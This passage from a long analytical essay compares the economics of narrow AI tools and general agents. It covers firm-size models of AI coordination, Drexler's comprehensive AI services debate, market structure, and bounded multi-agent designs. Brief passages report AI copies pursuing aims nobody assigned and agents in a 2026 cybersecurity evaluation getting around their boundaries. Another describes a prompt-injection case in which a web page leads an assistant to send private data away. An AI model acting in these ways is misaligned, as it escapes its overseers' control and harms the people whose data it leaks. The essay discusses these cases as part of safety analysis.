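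Later experiments with AI support Shah's original point. Liu's agents, which passed short notes to each other, and the Minecraft teams in the study by Kim and colleagues did much worse than a single agent even though they had no conflicting interests, so removing selfishness solves only some of the problems of working together.

Copies may also not want what their owner wants. In 2026, copies of a model worked together on aims that nobody had assigned. If copies agree with each other but not with the person in charge, their cooperation makes the problem worse. Patel, who gave his own account of automated firms a 25% chance of being roughly right, expects conflict to move to the top of the company, where outside shareholders would know as little as they do now and AI managers would know everything that happens inside.

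Shah and Dai agreed that a set of narrow services would still have conflicts of interest, because each service would have its own goal. Dai expected this to create pressure to replace the services with one general agent. Rewards alone can cause such a conflict in a tool portfolio. If the layout tool's developers reward it for short text and the translator's developers reward it for complete text, the tools will keep undoing each other's work. A company that owns both tools can change the rewards, as long as it can describe a good page, but a company that rents them from two suppliers has to persuade each supplier to change its tool's rewards.

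### One owner for every tool

If a single company or state owns every tool it needs, it has all the residual rights, no supplier can hold it up, and there is no negotiation between its tools. Only hand-off costs remain. Because it avoids contracting costs, such an owner would choose a portfolio over a general agent more often than a company that has to buy its tools.

Dai thought some governments might seek this position. Once it became possible, they could nationalize their productive resources, put them under one AI and outcompete countries that refused. Shah doubted that competition between countries would work like that, because inefficient companies go bankrupt in a market, but a country with a less efficient economy survives unless a war destroys it. He thought competition law would restrain companies, and worried more about governments that voters no longer controlled. Dai also recalled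 that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning against predicting the future from theory.

A single owner also loses the information that competitors provide. Patel, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A state with the only translation tool in the country cannot compare the tool's price or quality with a competitor's. The state could keep two competing tools for each task, but it would have to pay to develop both.

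The claim that a portfolio of narrow tools amounts to general capability is strongest when one owner controls all the tools. Seen from outside, an organization that can translate, write software, design proteins and manage a warehouse has broad abilities, whether it uses one system or forty. Judging what a company or state can do therefore requires counting the tools it can connect, as well as asking whether it has a general agent. If forty firms own the forty tools, any one of them can refuse to take part, raise its price or change its product, so the same tools provide less general capability.

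But errors at the hand-offs still multiply when the tools have the same owner. The portfolio also covers only the kinds of step for which somebody has built a tool. If it covers 95% of them, the gaps are spread at random, and a job needs ten different kinds of step, the portfolio can complete about 60% of such jobs without help.

A portfolio of narrow tools needs someone or something to fill the gaps and decide how to divide a job nobody has seen before. The owner can employ people for this or use a general agent as the coordinator. If people do it, they and the tools together have general capability, but the staff's working hours limit how much of it the owner can use. If a general agent does it, the portfolio can do nearly everything, but partly because the agent is not a narrow tool.

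## A model of firm size when workers can be copied

Dai argued without equations that a company staffed by copies of one AI could outgrow any human company. *Organizing Intelligence*, which Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in October 2026, supplies equations for this argument. In their model, every worker, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. *Competence* is skill at particular tasks, and it sets the level of output per worker. *Coordination* is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

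### Competence

The paper's main example has two tasks, coding and writing, as in a company that builds a software product and documents it. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

**L = 2 ÷ (1/ȳ₁ + 1/ȳ₂)**

Here ȳ₁ is the average coding skill in the firm and ȳ₂ the average writing skill. A coder with a coding skill of 9 and a writing skill of 1 who works alone scores 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse. If a firm employs equal numbers of both, each average is 5 and competence L is 5, nearly three times what either worker scores alone, even though their individual skills are unchanged.

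The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two skills. Doubling the coder's coding skill to 18 would raise the solo score only from 1.8 to 1.9, while raising the writing skill from 1 to 2 would lift it to 3.3. This is a milder version of Lazear's rule that the weakest skill sets an entrepreneur's earnings.

Tests that score one worker at a time can therefore mislead. An AI with a skill of 3 in both tasks outscores every coder and every writer in the example, but a firm of such AIs does worse than a firm of coders and writers that coordinates equally well.

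### Coordination and the best size

For a firm of m workers with total output F, output per worker is

**F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^c ÷ (1+m).**

The first factor after L is the gain from dividing the work. It rises quickly at first and levels off at e^φ, where Imas and colleagues set φ to 1.75. The next factor, (1+m)^c, is each worker's gain from building on colleagues' output, where c is the members' average coordination. Dividing by 1+m accounts for each worker having to spread their attention over more colleagues as the firm grows.

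If c is below 1, output per worker peaks at

**best size = φ ÷ (1 − c) − 1.**

The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm size is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1 = 6 members. Six coders and six writers split into two mixed firms of six produce 13.8 per worker, or 165.3 in total. In one firm of twelve they produce 158.9, because coordinating with more colleagues reduces output by more than the extra division of labor increases it. Competence multiplies output by the same factor at every size, so it does not affect the best size.

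The next table gives output per worker for a competence of 1. For any other competence, multiply by L.

| Workers | c = 0.75 | c = 0.95 | c = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 34 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |

At 0.95 the best firm has 34 workers. Above 1 there is no best size, because each additional worker raises the others' output by more than their lost attention reduces it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Imas and colleagues call an AI with this property *supercooperative*.

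A worker might be supercooperative if the whole firm learns from each member's experience. People can share only a little of what they learn. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company headed by a central AI that learns from everything its copies see, so each new copy improves the shared model. Models whose weights stay fixed during use cannot yet do this.

### What happens when firms can run copies

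The model has only six coders, six writers and two workers who are weak at both tasks but good at coordinating. A firm can run as many copies of the AI as it likes for 1 unit of money each. Scarce human skills earn a lasting premium, but an AI's skill earns its user none because anyone can run another copy.

Firms sell to two markets. In the *deep market*, buyers will take practically any amount at a price of up to 0.3 per unit. In the *niche market*, buyers want at most 200 units, and the price they will pay falls as they get more. The paper's four cases differ in the AI's skill, which is the same in both tasks, and in its coordination:

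| AI | Skill | Coordination | Best AI-only firm | Deep market | Niche market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the average person | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 copies | Many small firms, some with human workers | AI firms |
| More skilled | 12 | 0.78 | 7 copies | Many small AI firms with some human coordinators | Human specialists and AI |
| Better at coordinating | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | One giant AI firm | Human firms and mixed firms |
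| Better at both | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | One giant AI firm | Human specialists and AI |

Raising the AI's skill from 1.69 to 12 increases output per copy from 4.9 to 35.2 and cuts unit cost from 0.20 to 0.028. The best firm size is still about seven copies, so the industry grows by adding firms.

When coordination rises above 1, a firm's costs grow more slowly than its output. In a very large firm with a coordination of 1.05, ten times the output costs about 9 times as much. With a coordination of 0.95, it costs about 11.3 times as much, so ten separate firms are cheaper. Imas and colleagues prove that as a market grows without limit, each firm's share shrinks toward zero if coordination is below 1, and one firm ends up with almost all the output if it is above 1. If coordination keeps improving after that, the dominant firm uses fewer copies, because fewer can make everything buyers want.

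Human teams can compete in a niche market because it is too small for a giant firm and because the paper assumes that human specialists could earn only 0.25 elsewhere, a quarter of what a copy costs. At that wage, their teams produce at a cost of 0.018 a unit. With a coordination of 1.6, seven copies could make about 190 units at 0.037 each. If the specialists could earn 1 elsewhere, their teams' cost would be 0.073 a unit and the seven copies would undercut them.

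### An extension: specialized AI against general AI

The model has one type of AI, which is equally good at both tasks in all four cases, so the only specialists are people. The paper's definitions and output formula also allow for specialized AI models as team members, but the paper does not compare them with general AI. The comparison below is an extension of the paper's model.

Suppose one developer sells two narrow tools, a coding model with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writing model with the reverse. Another sells a general agent with the same skill g in both tasks. Every copy costs the same to run, and customers can have as many as they want. The narrow tools coordinate at 0.75, so a balanced team of six produces 13.8 per copy. A team of general agents has a competence of g. If it also coordinates at 0.75, it produces more per copy when g is above 5.

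Identical copies may coordinate better than two different models, since they can read each other's working state without translation. At a coordination of 0.85, the best team of general agents has about eleven members and produces 3.43 × g per copy, so a g of about 4.0 is enough. In the paper's comparison of AI with human specialists, AI with a skill of 4 takes over at a coordination of 0.852 if a person and a copy each cost 1. Specialist employment then falls from twelve to zero at once, and a switch between kinds of AI could be just as sudden.

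These break-even skills are probably too low. The formula averages skills across the whole team, so the writing models lower the coding average from 9 to 5, as if they had to write part of the code. A sensible company wouldn't use its tools this way. Imas and colleagues also present a version in which agents divide their time among tasks and each does what it is relatively best at. In a balanced team of narrow tools, half the copies code at 9 and half write at 9, which gives 4.5 of each per copy. A general agent that splits its time evenly gives g/2 of each, so it needs a g of 9 to match them.

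| Coordination of the general agents | Best team | Skill needed if the team averages its skills | Skill needed if each copy does its best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The last column fits a tool portfolio better. Its second row gives the common-sense result that a general agent with no advantage in coordination or cost has to be as good as each specialist at the specialist's own task. The rows below show how much weaker it can be if its copies work together better.

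If a copy of the general agent costs twice as much as a copy of a narrow tool, every skill in the table doubles. Better coordination can offset only part of such a cost gap. As long as coordination stays below 1, it can raise output per copy to at most 2.1 times what the narrow tools produce with coordination at 0.75. Fine-tuned translation models can have a much larger cost advantage than that.

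When coordination is above 1, even a weak general agent overtakes specialists if the firm grows large enough, but the firm may have to be enormous. With a skill of 1.5 and a coordination of 1.05, general agents overtake the team of six specialists at about 11,500 copies if teams average their skills. If each copy does its best task, the number rises to about 1.5 billion. The threshold is sharp only in a market without limits, and a company of ordinary size would hardly notice being just past it.

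### Does the formula matter?

Imas and colleagues call the formula in their example a little ad hoc, but its details do not affect the threshold. They prove the result about giant firms for any technology in which a very large firm's output grows as a power of its size, whatever happens at small sizes.

The other numbers do depend on φ, to different degrees. At a coordination of 0.75, the best firm has three members with a φ of 1 instead of 1.75, and eleven with a φ of 3. The skill a general agent needs at a coordination of 0.85 varies much less, between 4.3 and 3.8 in the version with average skills. The harmonic mean matters for the solo scores but hardly at all for the contest. If the two skills could fully replace each other, competence would be their plain average. A coder would then score 5 alone, and a mixed team would have no advantage over a team of coders. But a general agent would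 still need a 5 to match either, because its two skills are equal and any mean of two equal numbers is that number.

A firm in the model is a group whose members all have to coordinate with each other. Merging two teams of six reduces output in the example only because the merger forces all twelve to work as one group. An owner could instead keep the teams separate, as Dai suggests doing by running each division like a separate company, and still get 165.3. So below the threshold, the model limits the size of a team, but we can infer little from it about the size of a company. Who should own the teams depends on the contracts between them, which the model leaves out.

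### Can one number describe coordination?

The paper treats coordination as a property of the worker and uses the average for a mixed firm. Experiments suggest that it depends at least as much on the job. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the same AI models did better in teams on financial analysis and worse in teams on planning in Minecraft. In Chai's simulations, the order in which steps have to happen also limits how many agents are useful.

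An average also cannot represent how well two particular models work together. Two narrow tools might each coordinate well with their own copies but badly with each other, for example because they expect different file formats. Such hand-off problems matter for a portfolio, but the model can represent them only by lowering both tools' scores. The coordination of 0.75 for narrow tools in the extension is therefore a guess about pairs of models, although the model treats it as a property of each tool.

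The model probably undervalues a good coordinator for the same reason. Adding the two human coordinators, each with a skill of 1 in both tasks and a coordination of 0.97, raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0. Output per member falls from 13.8 to 13.0, but the coordinators are worth hiring because specialists are scarce. If firms could copy the specialists, the case for coordinators would be weaker. In a team of six, another specialist adds 13.8 and the first coordinator only about 8.7, so a coordinating agent is worth adding only if it costs less than about 63% as much as a specialist. The planner in Cursor's agent teams was instead valuable because its instructions let much cheaper models do the work. An average can't represent a planner that changes what the other members do.

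### Can anyone replace the giant firm?

The model assumes very strong competition. Active firms break even, and an outsider can propose to replace the whole industry. The proposal succeeds if the outsider gains and consumers and workers are at least as well off as before. Even a firm that makes everything cannot charge more than its costs, because an outsider would replace it. Economists call such a market contestable.

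Above the threshold, the giant firm's cost per unit falls toward zero in the deep market. Under perfect contestability the price falls with it, and buyers get almost everything they want. A monopolist that nobody could replace would charge 0.15, half of the most that any buyer would pay, and sell half as much. To replace a firm that runs a million copies, a newcomer would have to rent about as much computing capacity again before earning anything.

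In the model, every firm can also rent the same AI for the same price, however many copies it runs. If a single company owned the only supercooperative AI, it could charge a markup or use the AI in its own business, and rivals with weaker agents could not threaten it. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one firm from taking over. They present their scenarios as results of the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

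### Where current AI stands

There is some evidence about which side of the threshold today's AI is on. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's analysis of agent teams and put the exponent for current systems between 0.48 and 0.68. This exponent is the same as coordination in their formula, so with a φ of 1.75 the best team would have two to four copies.

The estimate is rough. Ord's rule, which Clark quotes, measures the value of extra agents by how many tokens a single agent would need to match them. That gives the model's exponent only if a single agent's output grows in proportion to its tokens, and its progress per token may well fall as it keeps working on a problem. Ord's example is a team of four, whereas the threshold concerns very large firms. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner, and Imas and colleagues say it probably understates the value of teams as a result.

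It also does not show whether AI coordinates worse than people. The human scores of 0.75 and 0.97 are made up for the example, and the paper does not report a measured exponent for human teams.

The cost of communication between copies is a further complication. In the model, each copy costs 1 however large its firm is, but Epoch AI reported in 2025 that Claude Research, Anthropic's team of research agents, used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Imas and colleagues would like benchmarks to run different numbers of identical copies with the same compute per copy and measure how output grows. The result would depend heavily on the task. On a long list of unrelated jobs, copies that ignore each other already produce in proportion to their number, so the benchmark would give an exponent of 1 even without cooperation.

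Data on firms are also hard to interpret. Imas and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Koning in which startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups. They consider this consistent with AI that has become skilled without learning to coordinate. But firm size in the model includes copies as well as people. By that measure, a startup with 15 employees and 200 agents is larger than one with 20 employees and no agents, though payroll records would show the opposite. To settle this, researchers would need data on firms' spending on computing as well as wages, which Imas and colleagues also call for.

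Observers disagree about how much coordination will improve. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that adding more agents will bring dramatic gains in capability. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, had expected that people would have to design organizations for agents much as they build companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he says he was wrong and now thinks AI can learn to organize work itself. If he is right, the exponent could rise a lot and still stay below 1. An increase from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the best team size in the formula from about three copies to about sixteen, and the deep market would still have room for many firms.

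## Specialized services and general agents in competition

Since at least 2016, people who study AI risk have argued about whether the market will favor one general agent or many narrow tools. Many think an agent that makes its own plans is harder to control than a set of single-purpose tools. If buyers prefer general agents anyway, the tools' greater safety won't help much.

### Drexler's services and Hanson's firms

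Eric Drexler's 2019 report described future AI as a collection of services. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources and then stops. A translation service may need to know a great deal about engineering and law, but it only translates. One of the services builds new services, so the collection can grow whenever a customer brings a task that no existing service covers. Drexler expected the collection to do any task people can do, at least as well as they do, and called it *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. According to the summary in AI safety researcher Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Drexler expected little demand for a single AI that carries out large projects by itself, because services could do those projects as well or better.

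In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson treated the competition between specialized services and general agents as a make-or-buy question. He compared the fear of one AI that does everything with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would then merge. Most scholars today, he wrote, don't expect even unregulated firms to become huge. Smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless the work has to fit closely with a firm's main decisions or is hard to contract for. Hanson saw no reason to expect AI to break this pattern, and pointed out that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure.

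The history of firms is a good guide to AI only if the same things limit the size of firms and AI systems. If firms stay small because a manager can keep track of only so many people, AI managers could relax that limit. But some tasks have to be closely coordinated whoever does them, and Drexler's critics focused on those.

### Tasks that do not split

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks split into separate parts. His comments relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas could pass this impression to another service that wrote the essay. Liu's agents later had a smaller version of this problem, losing track of hidden rules when they passed each other short notes.

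Ngo accepted that a general AI could have parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does and how the parts connect, arguing that people aren't smart enough to find the best divisions. Rohin Shah made a related objection, which Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. In fields such as computer vision, engineers used to design a series of separate stages, but training one system *end to end*, from raw input to final output, worked better. Shah expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computation, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it.

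Another of Ngo's arguments is in effect about economies of scope. Because most tasks draw on the same mental abilities, he expected one system to be more efficient than many, especially if it can pick up a new task without retraining. He also thought that whatever combines the services for each new job would need broad knowledge of the world and long-term planning, so it might itself be a general agent. He guessed that Drexler would build this coordinator out of bounded services too, in which case they would again disagree about how well the work can be divided.

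Ngo also expected competition to remove human checks. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate tools then merge into one system that decides and acts. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson also quotes, considered a search for a cancer cure in which people check each smaller goal before AI services pursue it. He thought the checks might delay the cure by hours to months. He had not found a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong incentive to use a single agent, but called this one close enough to be unsettling.

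### Advice and action

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favors "agent AIs", which act on their own, over "tool AIs", which only give information, such as a route on a map, and leave a person to decide what to do with it. This distinction differs from the one between narrow tools and general agents, because a tool AI can be very broad and an agent AI can be very narrow.

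Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As some steps in a process get faster, the slowest remaining step takes up a growing share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to prepare a manual and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 15, and the person now accounts for two thirds of it. Even if the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the total stays above 10 minutes. Branwen's example is a share-trading program in which a person causes half of the delay. Speeding up the program alone can never make the trades more than twice as fast.

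The person working with a program may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to run other software gets better results from the same resources. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should never do worse than an adviser. This last argument doesn't account for the permissions, security and testing that an agent needs to order a print run and an adviser doesn't.

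Branwen's essay is a stronger argument against requiring human approval than against specialization. A share-trading program, for example, does nothing except trade, yet it acts without approval. A company could likewise let its translation tool pass files straight to its layout tool, with one check at the end. Branwen expects that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once will slow the move to agents, but that the economic pressure will remain.

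### How the forecasts have done

Drexler returned to the subject in 2025 on his site, AI Prospects, after language models proved far more general than he had expected. In his newer account, a large general model coordinates specialists, as an aircraft's main contractor coordinates its chain of specialized suppliers. His example is Biomni, a system from a Stanford research group in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

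This is also an answer to Ngo's worry about the coordinator. Drexler thinks a coordinator has to know what to ask for but doesn't need to know all the answers. Its developers could therefore leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data and control which outside resources it can use. But he concedes that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources.

| Forecast | Record so far |
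|---|---|
| Drexler: little demand for one AI that carries out whole projects | Wrong. Companies sell general agents for this, and a Claude model planned and ran a protein-design campaign |
| Drexler: learning a task and doing it stay separate | Mostly right. Weights normally stay fixed during use |
| Ngo: tasks share abilities, so one system will serve many | Right. Most AI products for language work start from a general model |
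| Shah: one system trained end to end will beat structured ones | Right for medical exams and contest mathematics, not yet for predicting protein structures |
| Branwen: AI that acts will displace AI that advises | Largely right for software, less so where mistakes are costly |
| Hanson: services will stay smaller than people fear | Mixed. General models cover more tasks than he expected, but no firm supplies everything |

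Ngo conceded to Drexler that AI services would replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. An AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers, for example, without understanding the law as people do. This concession looks worse today than Ngo's objections do, because developers instead built general models that became useful in law, programming and medicine at about the same time.

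Drexler's newer picture fits current practice better, partly because it is harder to contradict. Many of Biomni's specialists are databases and ordinary programs, and nearly any general agent that uses software would fit that picture. A stricter test is whether a general model does better by delegating work to a narrower AI model than by doing it itself. In protein design, it still does better by delegating structure prediction. Delegation probably also reduced the cost of Cursor's rebuilding of SQLite.

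### How a general input becomes an industry

Participants in the 2019 debate did not anticipate today's market, in which a few companies make general models and many others build specialized products on top of them. The theory in Stigler's *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951) fits this market better. Stigler started from a problem in Adam Smith's argument. If dividing labor further always lowers a larger producer's costs, the largest firm in each industry should drive out the rest, yet many industries are competitive.

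Stigler answered by treating a firm as a series of functions, such as buying materials, making parts and selling the product. Some functions get cheaper per unit as volume grows, and others get more expensive. In a small industry, each firm has to perform all of them, because no function has enough volume to support a specialist. As the industry grows, a specialist supplier takes over the functions that get cheaper with volume and performs them for all the firms. The first supplier is a monopolist, but it can't charge customers more than it would cost them to do the work themselves. With further growth, competing suppliers enter.

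General models have high fixed costs, which a supplier can spread over many customers. Suppose it costs €60 million a year to keep a good general model up to date. A legal software company that needs one and has no supplier must spend the whole €60 million itself. If twenty companies in law, accounting and medicine need one, a single supplier can cover its costs by charging each €3 million. Without competition, it could charge each almost €60 million, because a customer that left would have to spend €60 million on its own model. But a second supplier with half of the customers could cover its costs at €6 million each, so competition should hold the price to about that level.

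In Stigler's historical example, early cotton mills each built a machine shop to make and repair their own machines. These shops grew into a separate industry, which over time dropped sidelines such as locomotives. When the cotton market shrank in the 1920s, the machinery firms took on new products, including oil burners and refrigerators. Stigler also compared two surveys of American manufacturers with several plants and found that the share with one plant supplying another fell from 13.0% in 1919 to 10.0% in 1937. He did not consider this conclusive, partly because companies with several plants had probably become more important in the economy.

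Later work added conditions to Stigler's prediction. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, confirmed it in a formal model for markets where anyone can enter and firms compete. Entry into the market for the strongest models is expensive. Open-weight models partly offset this, because any hosting company can download one and sell access to it without having trained it. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (de Fontenay and Hogendorn, 2005) shows that firms can also fail to coordinate on a division of labor that would make them better off. For example, law firms may each keep their own tool for checking contracts because nobody offers a specialized one, and nobody may offer one because the firms already have their own. The paper adds that established firms can sometimes take advantage of such failures.

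A market's mix of customers matters as well as its total size. *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market* (Bresnahan and Gambardella, 1998) studies "general specialties", fields of expertise that many industries can use. Suppliers of a general specialty gain when more kinds of customers appear, but as individual customers grow larger, they have more reason to develop their own technology.

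The earlier fine-tuned tool, which costs $100,000 and saves 2 cents a call, illustrates the difference. Suppose the whole market makes a billion calls while the tool is useful.

| Customers | Calls each | Saving from an own tool | Cost of the tool | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | Rent the general model |
| 10 | 100 million | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | Make a tool |

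The total is the same in both rows, but only the large customers make their own tools. Forrester's examples of companies with custom models fit this pattern, since several are large firms. These companies start from open general models, so a separate industry still does the general part of the work.

### When the supplier enters its customers' business

Stigler named an opposing force. If a monopolist sets the price of an input too high, buyers try to produce it themselves. A coal cartel formed in western Germany in 1893 constantly had this trouble with the steel companies that bought its fuel. Government policy can have the same effect. When American price controls in the 1940s kept materials cheap but scarce, firms bought their suppliers to get around the controls, and radio manufacturers began making cabinets. Hanson adds current examples, such as taxes and regulations that apply to exchanges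 between firms but not within them.

Makers of general models have their own reason to integrate. The economist Christian Catalini writes in *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다* ("The AI market is splitting three ways", 2026), a column in a Korean business newspaper, that if a company sells only general intelligence, much of the value goes to whoever applies it to actual work. The leading developers have therefore moved from selling access to models toward finished products for programming, finance, law, design, medicine and office work. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, for life scientists, is one example. Owning both the model and the application also removes one of the two markups that customers would otherwise pay.

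The same moves can drive customers away. Catalini recalls that in 2017 Walmart told some of its technology suppliers not to run its work on Amazon's cloud service. Spending money there strengthened Walmart's most dangerous competitor, though Walmart had no complaint about the service itself. Netflix uses Amazon's cloud even though Amazon also sells films, because Netflix competes with only one part of Amazon's business.

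Suppose a model maker earns a profit of €5 million a year from supplying legal software companies. Its own legal product would earn €12 million a year but end those sales, for a net gain of €7 million. If it also earns €100 million a year from customers in other fields, the launch reduces its total profit once it loses more than 7% of that business because customers fear it will compete with them too. A supplier with more business in other fields therefore has more to lose by competing with its customers in one field.

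This restraint works only if customers can leave. Catalini thinks companies first tried open-weight models because they were cheap and stayed because they wanted control. Developers responded by cutting the prices of their basic models and by promising not to store or train on customers' data. A supplier that keeps those promises can still raise prices, withdraw a model or launch a rival product. In his view, the large developers lack a believable promise to remain suppliers.

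Cursor competes with its own suppliers. It sells programming tools that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies sell programming agents of their own. Cursor also makes a cheap coding model, Composer. A company in that position can keep buying the strongest models for planning while moving routine work to its own model, and it can move more if its suppliers raise their prices.

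Catalini divides AI spending into three businesses:

| Business | Typical work | Who he expects to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap general AI | Summaries, translation, simple programming | Open-weight models in large part, with most of the use and low revenue per use |
| Frontier general AI | New research, hard programming, vague assignments | The leading developers, for as long as they stay ahead |
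| Specialized AI that the customer controls | Insurance claims, lending, supply planning | Companies that combine open-weight models with their own records |

He expects most corporate spending to end up in the last row, largely on computers, data, testing and security rather than model fees. This is a forecast, since the column gives no figures for the three businesses. The evidence on cheap translation models and on escalation supports the first row. Andrew Ng reports that the vast majority of his teams' applications use no fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution about the last row, although a few important systems could still account for most of the spending.

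### A generalist in an auction of specialists

Actual markets mix skill with brand, price and contracts, so it is hard to tell why a specialist wins. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a small artificial market in which AI agents compete for each step of a job. Each agent has a fixed bid, an amount of money, and two prompts that tell it when to offer its services and what to do. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that offer to act wins the turn. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first to act. An agent keeps any task reward its action earns.

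Suppose three agents answer a question about a company's accounts, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 2 | 3 from the reader | 1 |
| Reader | 3 | 5 from the answerer | 2 |
| Answerer | 5 | 10 for a correct answer | 5 |

The searcher doesn't receive the reward directly, but earns money because its work is useful to the reader. If the answer is wrong, the answerer loses 5. After enough failures it goes bankrupt, and the system replaces it with an agent that has a revised prompt. Agents also pay rent, so an agent that never wins a turn eventually disappears. Successful agents produce new ones with slightly different prompts.

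Qi and colleagues tested populations of deliberately limited agents on five kinds of task. On questions about company filings, where each agent could use only one tool, the population's score rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks. A single agent with the same model and all the tools scored 45%. On school mathematics problems with a small model from 2024, the best run reached 57.0%, above the 51.9% the model scored alone. The average across runs was 43.9%, so a typical population did worse than the model alone.

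They also tested whether a generalist would take over the market for company filings. They added an agent that could use all four tools: a search of official filings, a web search, a page reader and a document retriever. The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to one agent, while the specialists in filings and in web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The filings specialist's prompt came to include instructions to check for the exact company, type of filing and fiscal year. The generalist's prompt grew into a long list of general cautions, such as breaking the question into parts and checking every number against its source.

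Qi and colleagues conclude that a generalist with a broad prompt loses to specialists with focused ones. This disadvantage is real, but an agent that opens a skill folder only when it needs one avoids much of it. All the agents also ran on the same model with fixed weights, so the experiment compares ways of instructing a general model. It provides little evidence about how a fine-tuned specialist would do against a stronger general model.

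The auction's rules may also have hurt the generalist. Bids never change, and each new agent enters with a bid slightly above its rivals' bids so that it gets at least one turn. A growing family of specialists can therefore keep outbidding an older generalist until the specialists run out of money. The auction also sells one step at a time, while a company that hires a general agent usually buys the finished job. The test covered one benchmark and counted which agents survived, but it did not compare scores with and without the generalist, which would be needed to show whether the company asking the questions was better off.

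### Would buyers pay for bounded parts?

Drexler and Qi et al. expect specialists to outperform general agents. Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al. (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, recommend specialists even if they perform somewhat worse. They propose deliberately limiting what each agent can see, remember, plan and do, and connecting the agents through channels that people can inspect. They accept less general capability per unit of computation in exchange for being able to isolate failures and restrict harmful abilities.

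One of their examples is an office assistant that can read private data, read web pages written by strangers and send external messages. A malicious page could instruct it to send the private data away. Splitting the job removes the danger if the agent that reads web pages can't see private data. The machine maker could likewise give its translation tool the drawings of unreleased machines but no internet access, and use a separate tool with no access to the drawings to look up safety standards.

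Hyland and colleagues recognize the problem Ngo raised, that a fully general coordinator with access to everything would bring back the single system they want to avoid. They suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, having several coordinators check each other, and leaving decisions to humans where safety is at stake. Each of these measures adds hand-offs or waiting time. For jobs whose steps depend heavily on each other, they would use a single system instead of bounded agents.

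They give mostly economic reasons why developers have built general systems. One product can serve many uses and collect data from all of them, and developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be. Whether competition leaves room for bounded systems depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose a general agent costs €1.00 per job and causes €20,000 of damage once in 10,000 jobs, which averages €2.00 per job. Bounded tools cost €1.60 per job and cause the same damage once in 40,000 jobs, which averages €0.50 per job.

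| Share of the damage that the buyer pays | General agent | Bounded tools |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €3.00 | €2.10 |
| 40% | €1.80 | €1.80 |
| 10% | €1.20 | €1.65 |

If buyers bear all the damage, they choose the bounded tools even without regulation. If most of the damage falls on strangers, a company that chooses the safer system has higher costs than its competitors. A bank that loses its own money is close to the first row, and a company whose agent leaks other people's data may be close to the last. Liability law can move a market from one row to another.

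Regulation can also change the price of the systems themselves. Hyland and colleagues point out that the heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act fall on general-purpose models, which could encourage specialized ones. But the Act also has strict rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, even when the tool is narrow. Hanson's warning applies here too, because the fixed cost of complying favors large firms. A duty that costs €1 million a year takes 2% of revenue at a company with sales of €50 million, and half at one with sales of €2 million.

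The lower accident rate in the example also depends on agents staying within their boundaries, and the agents in the July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation got around theirs. Hyland and colleagues warn that extra agents protect against failure only when the agents fail independently, and that shared training data and tools make independent failure less likely. A hundred specialists fine-tuned from one base model can inherit the same flaw, so a company that wants them to check each other may have to pay for tools built on different models.
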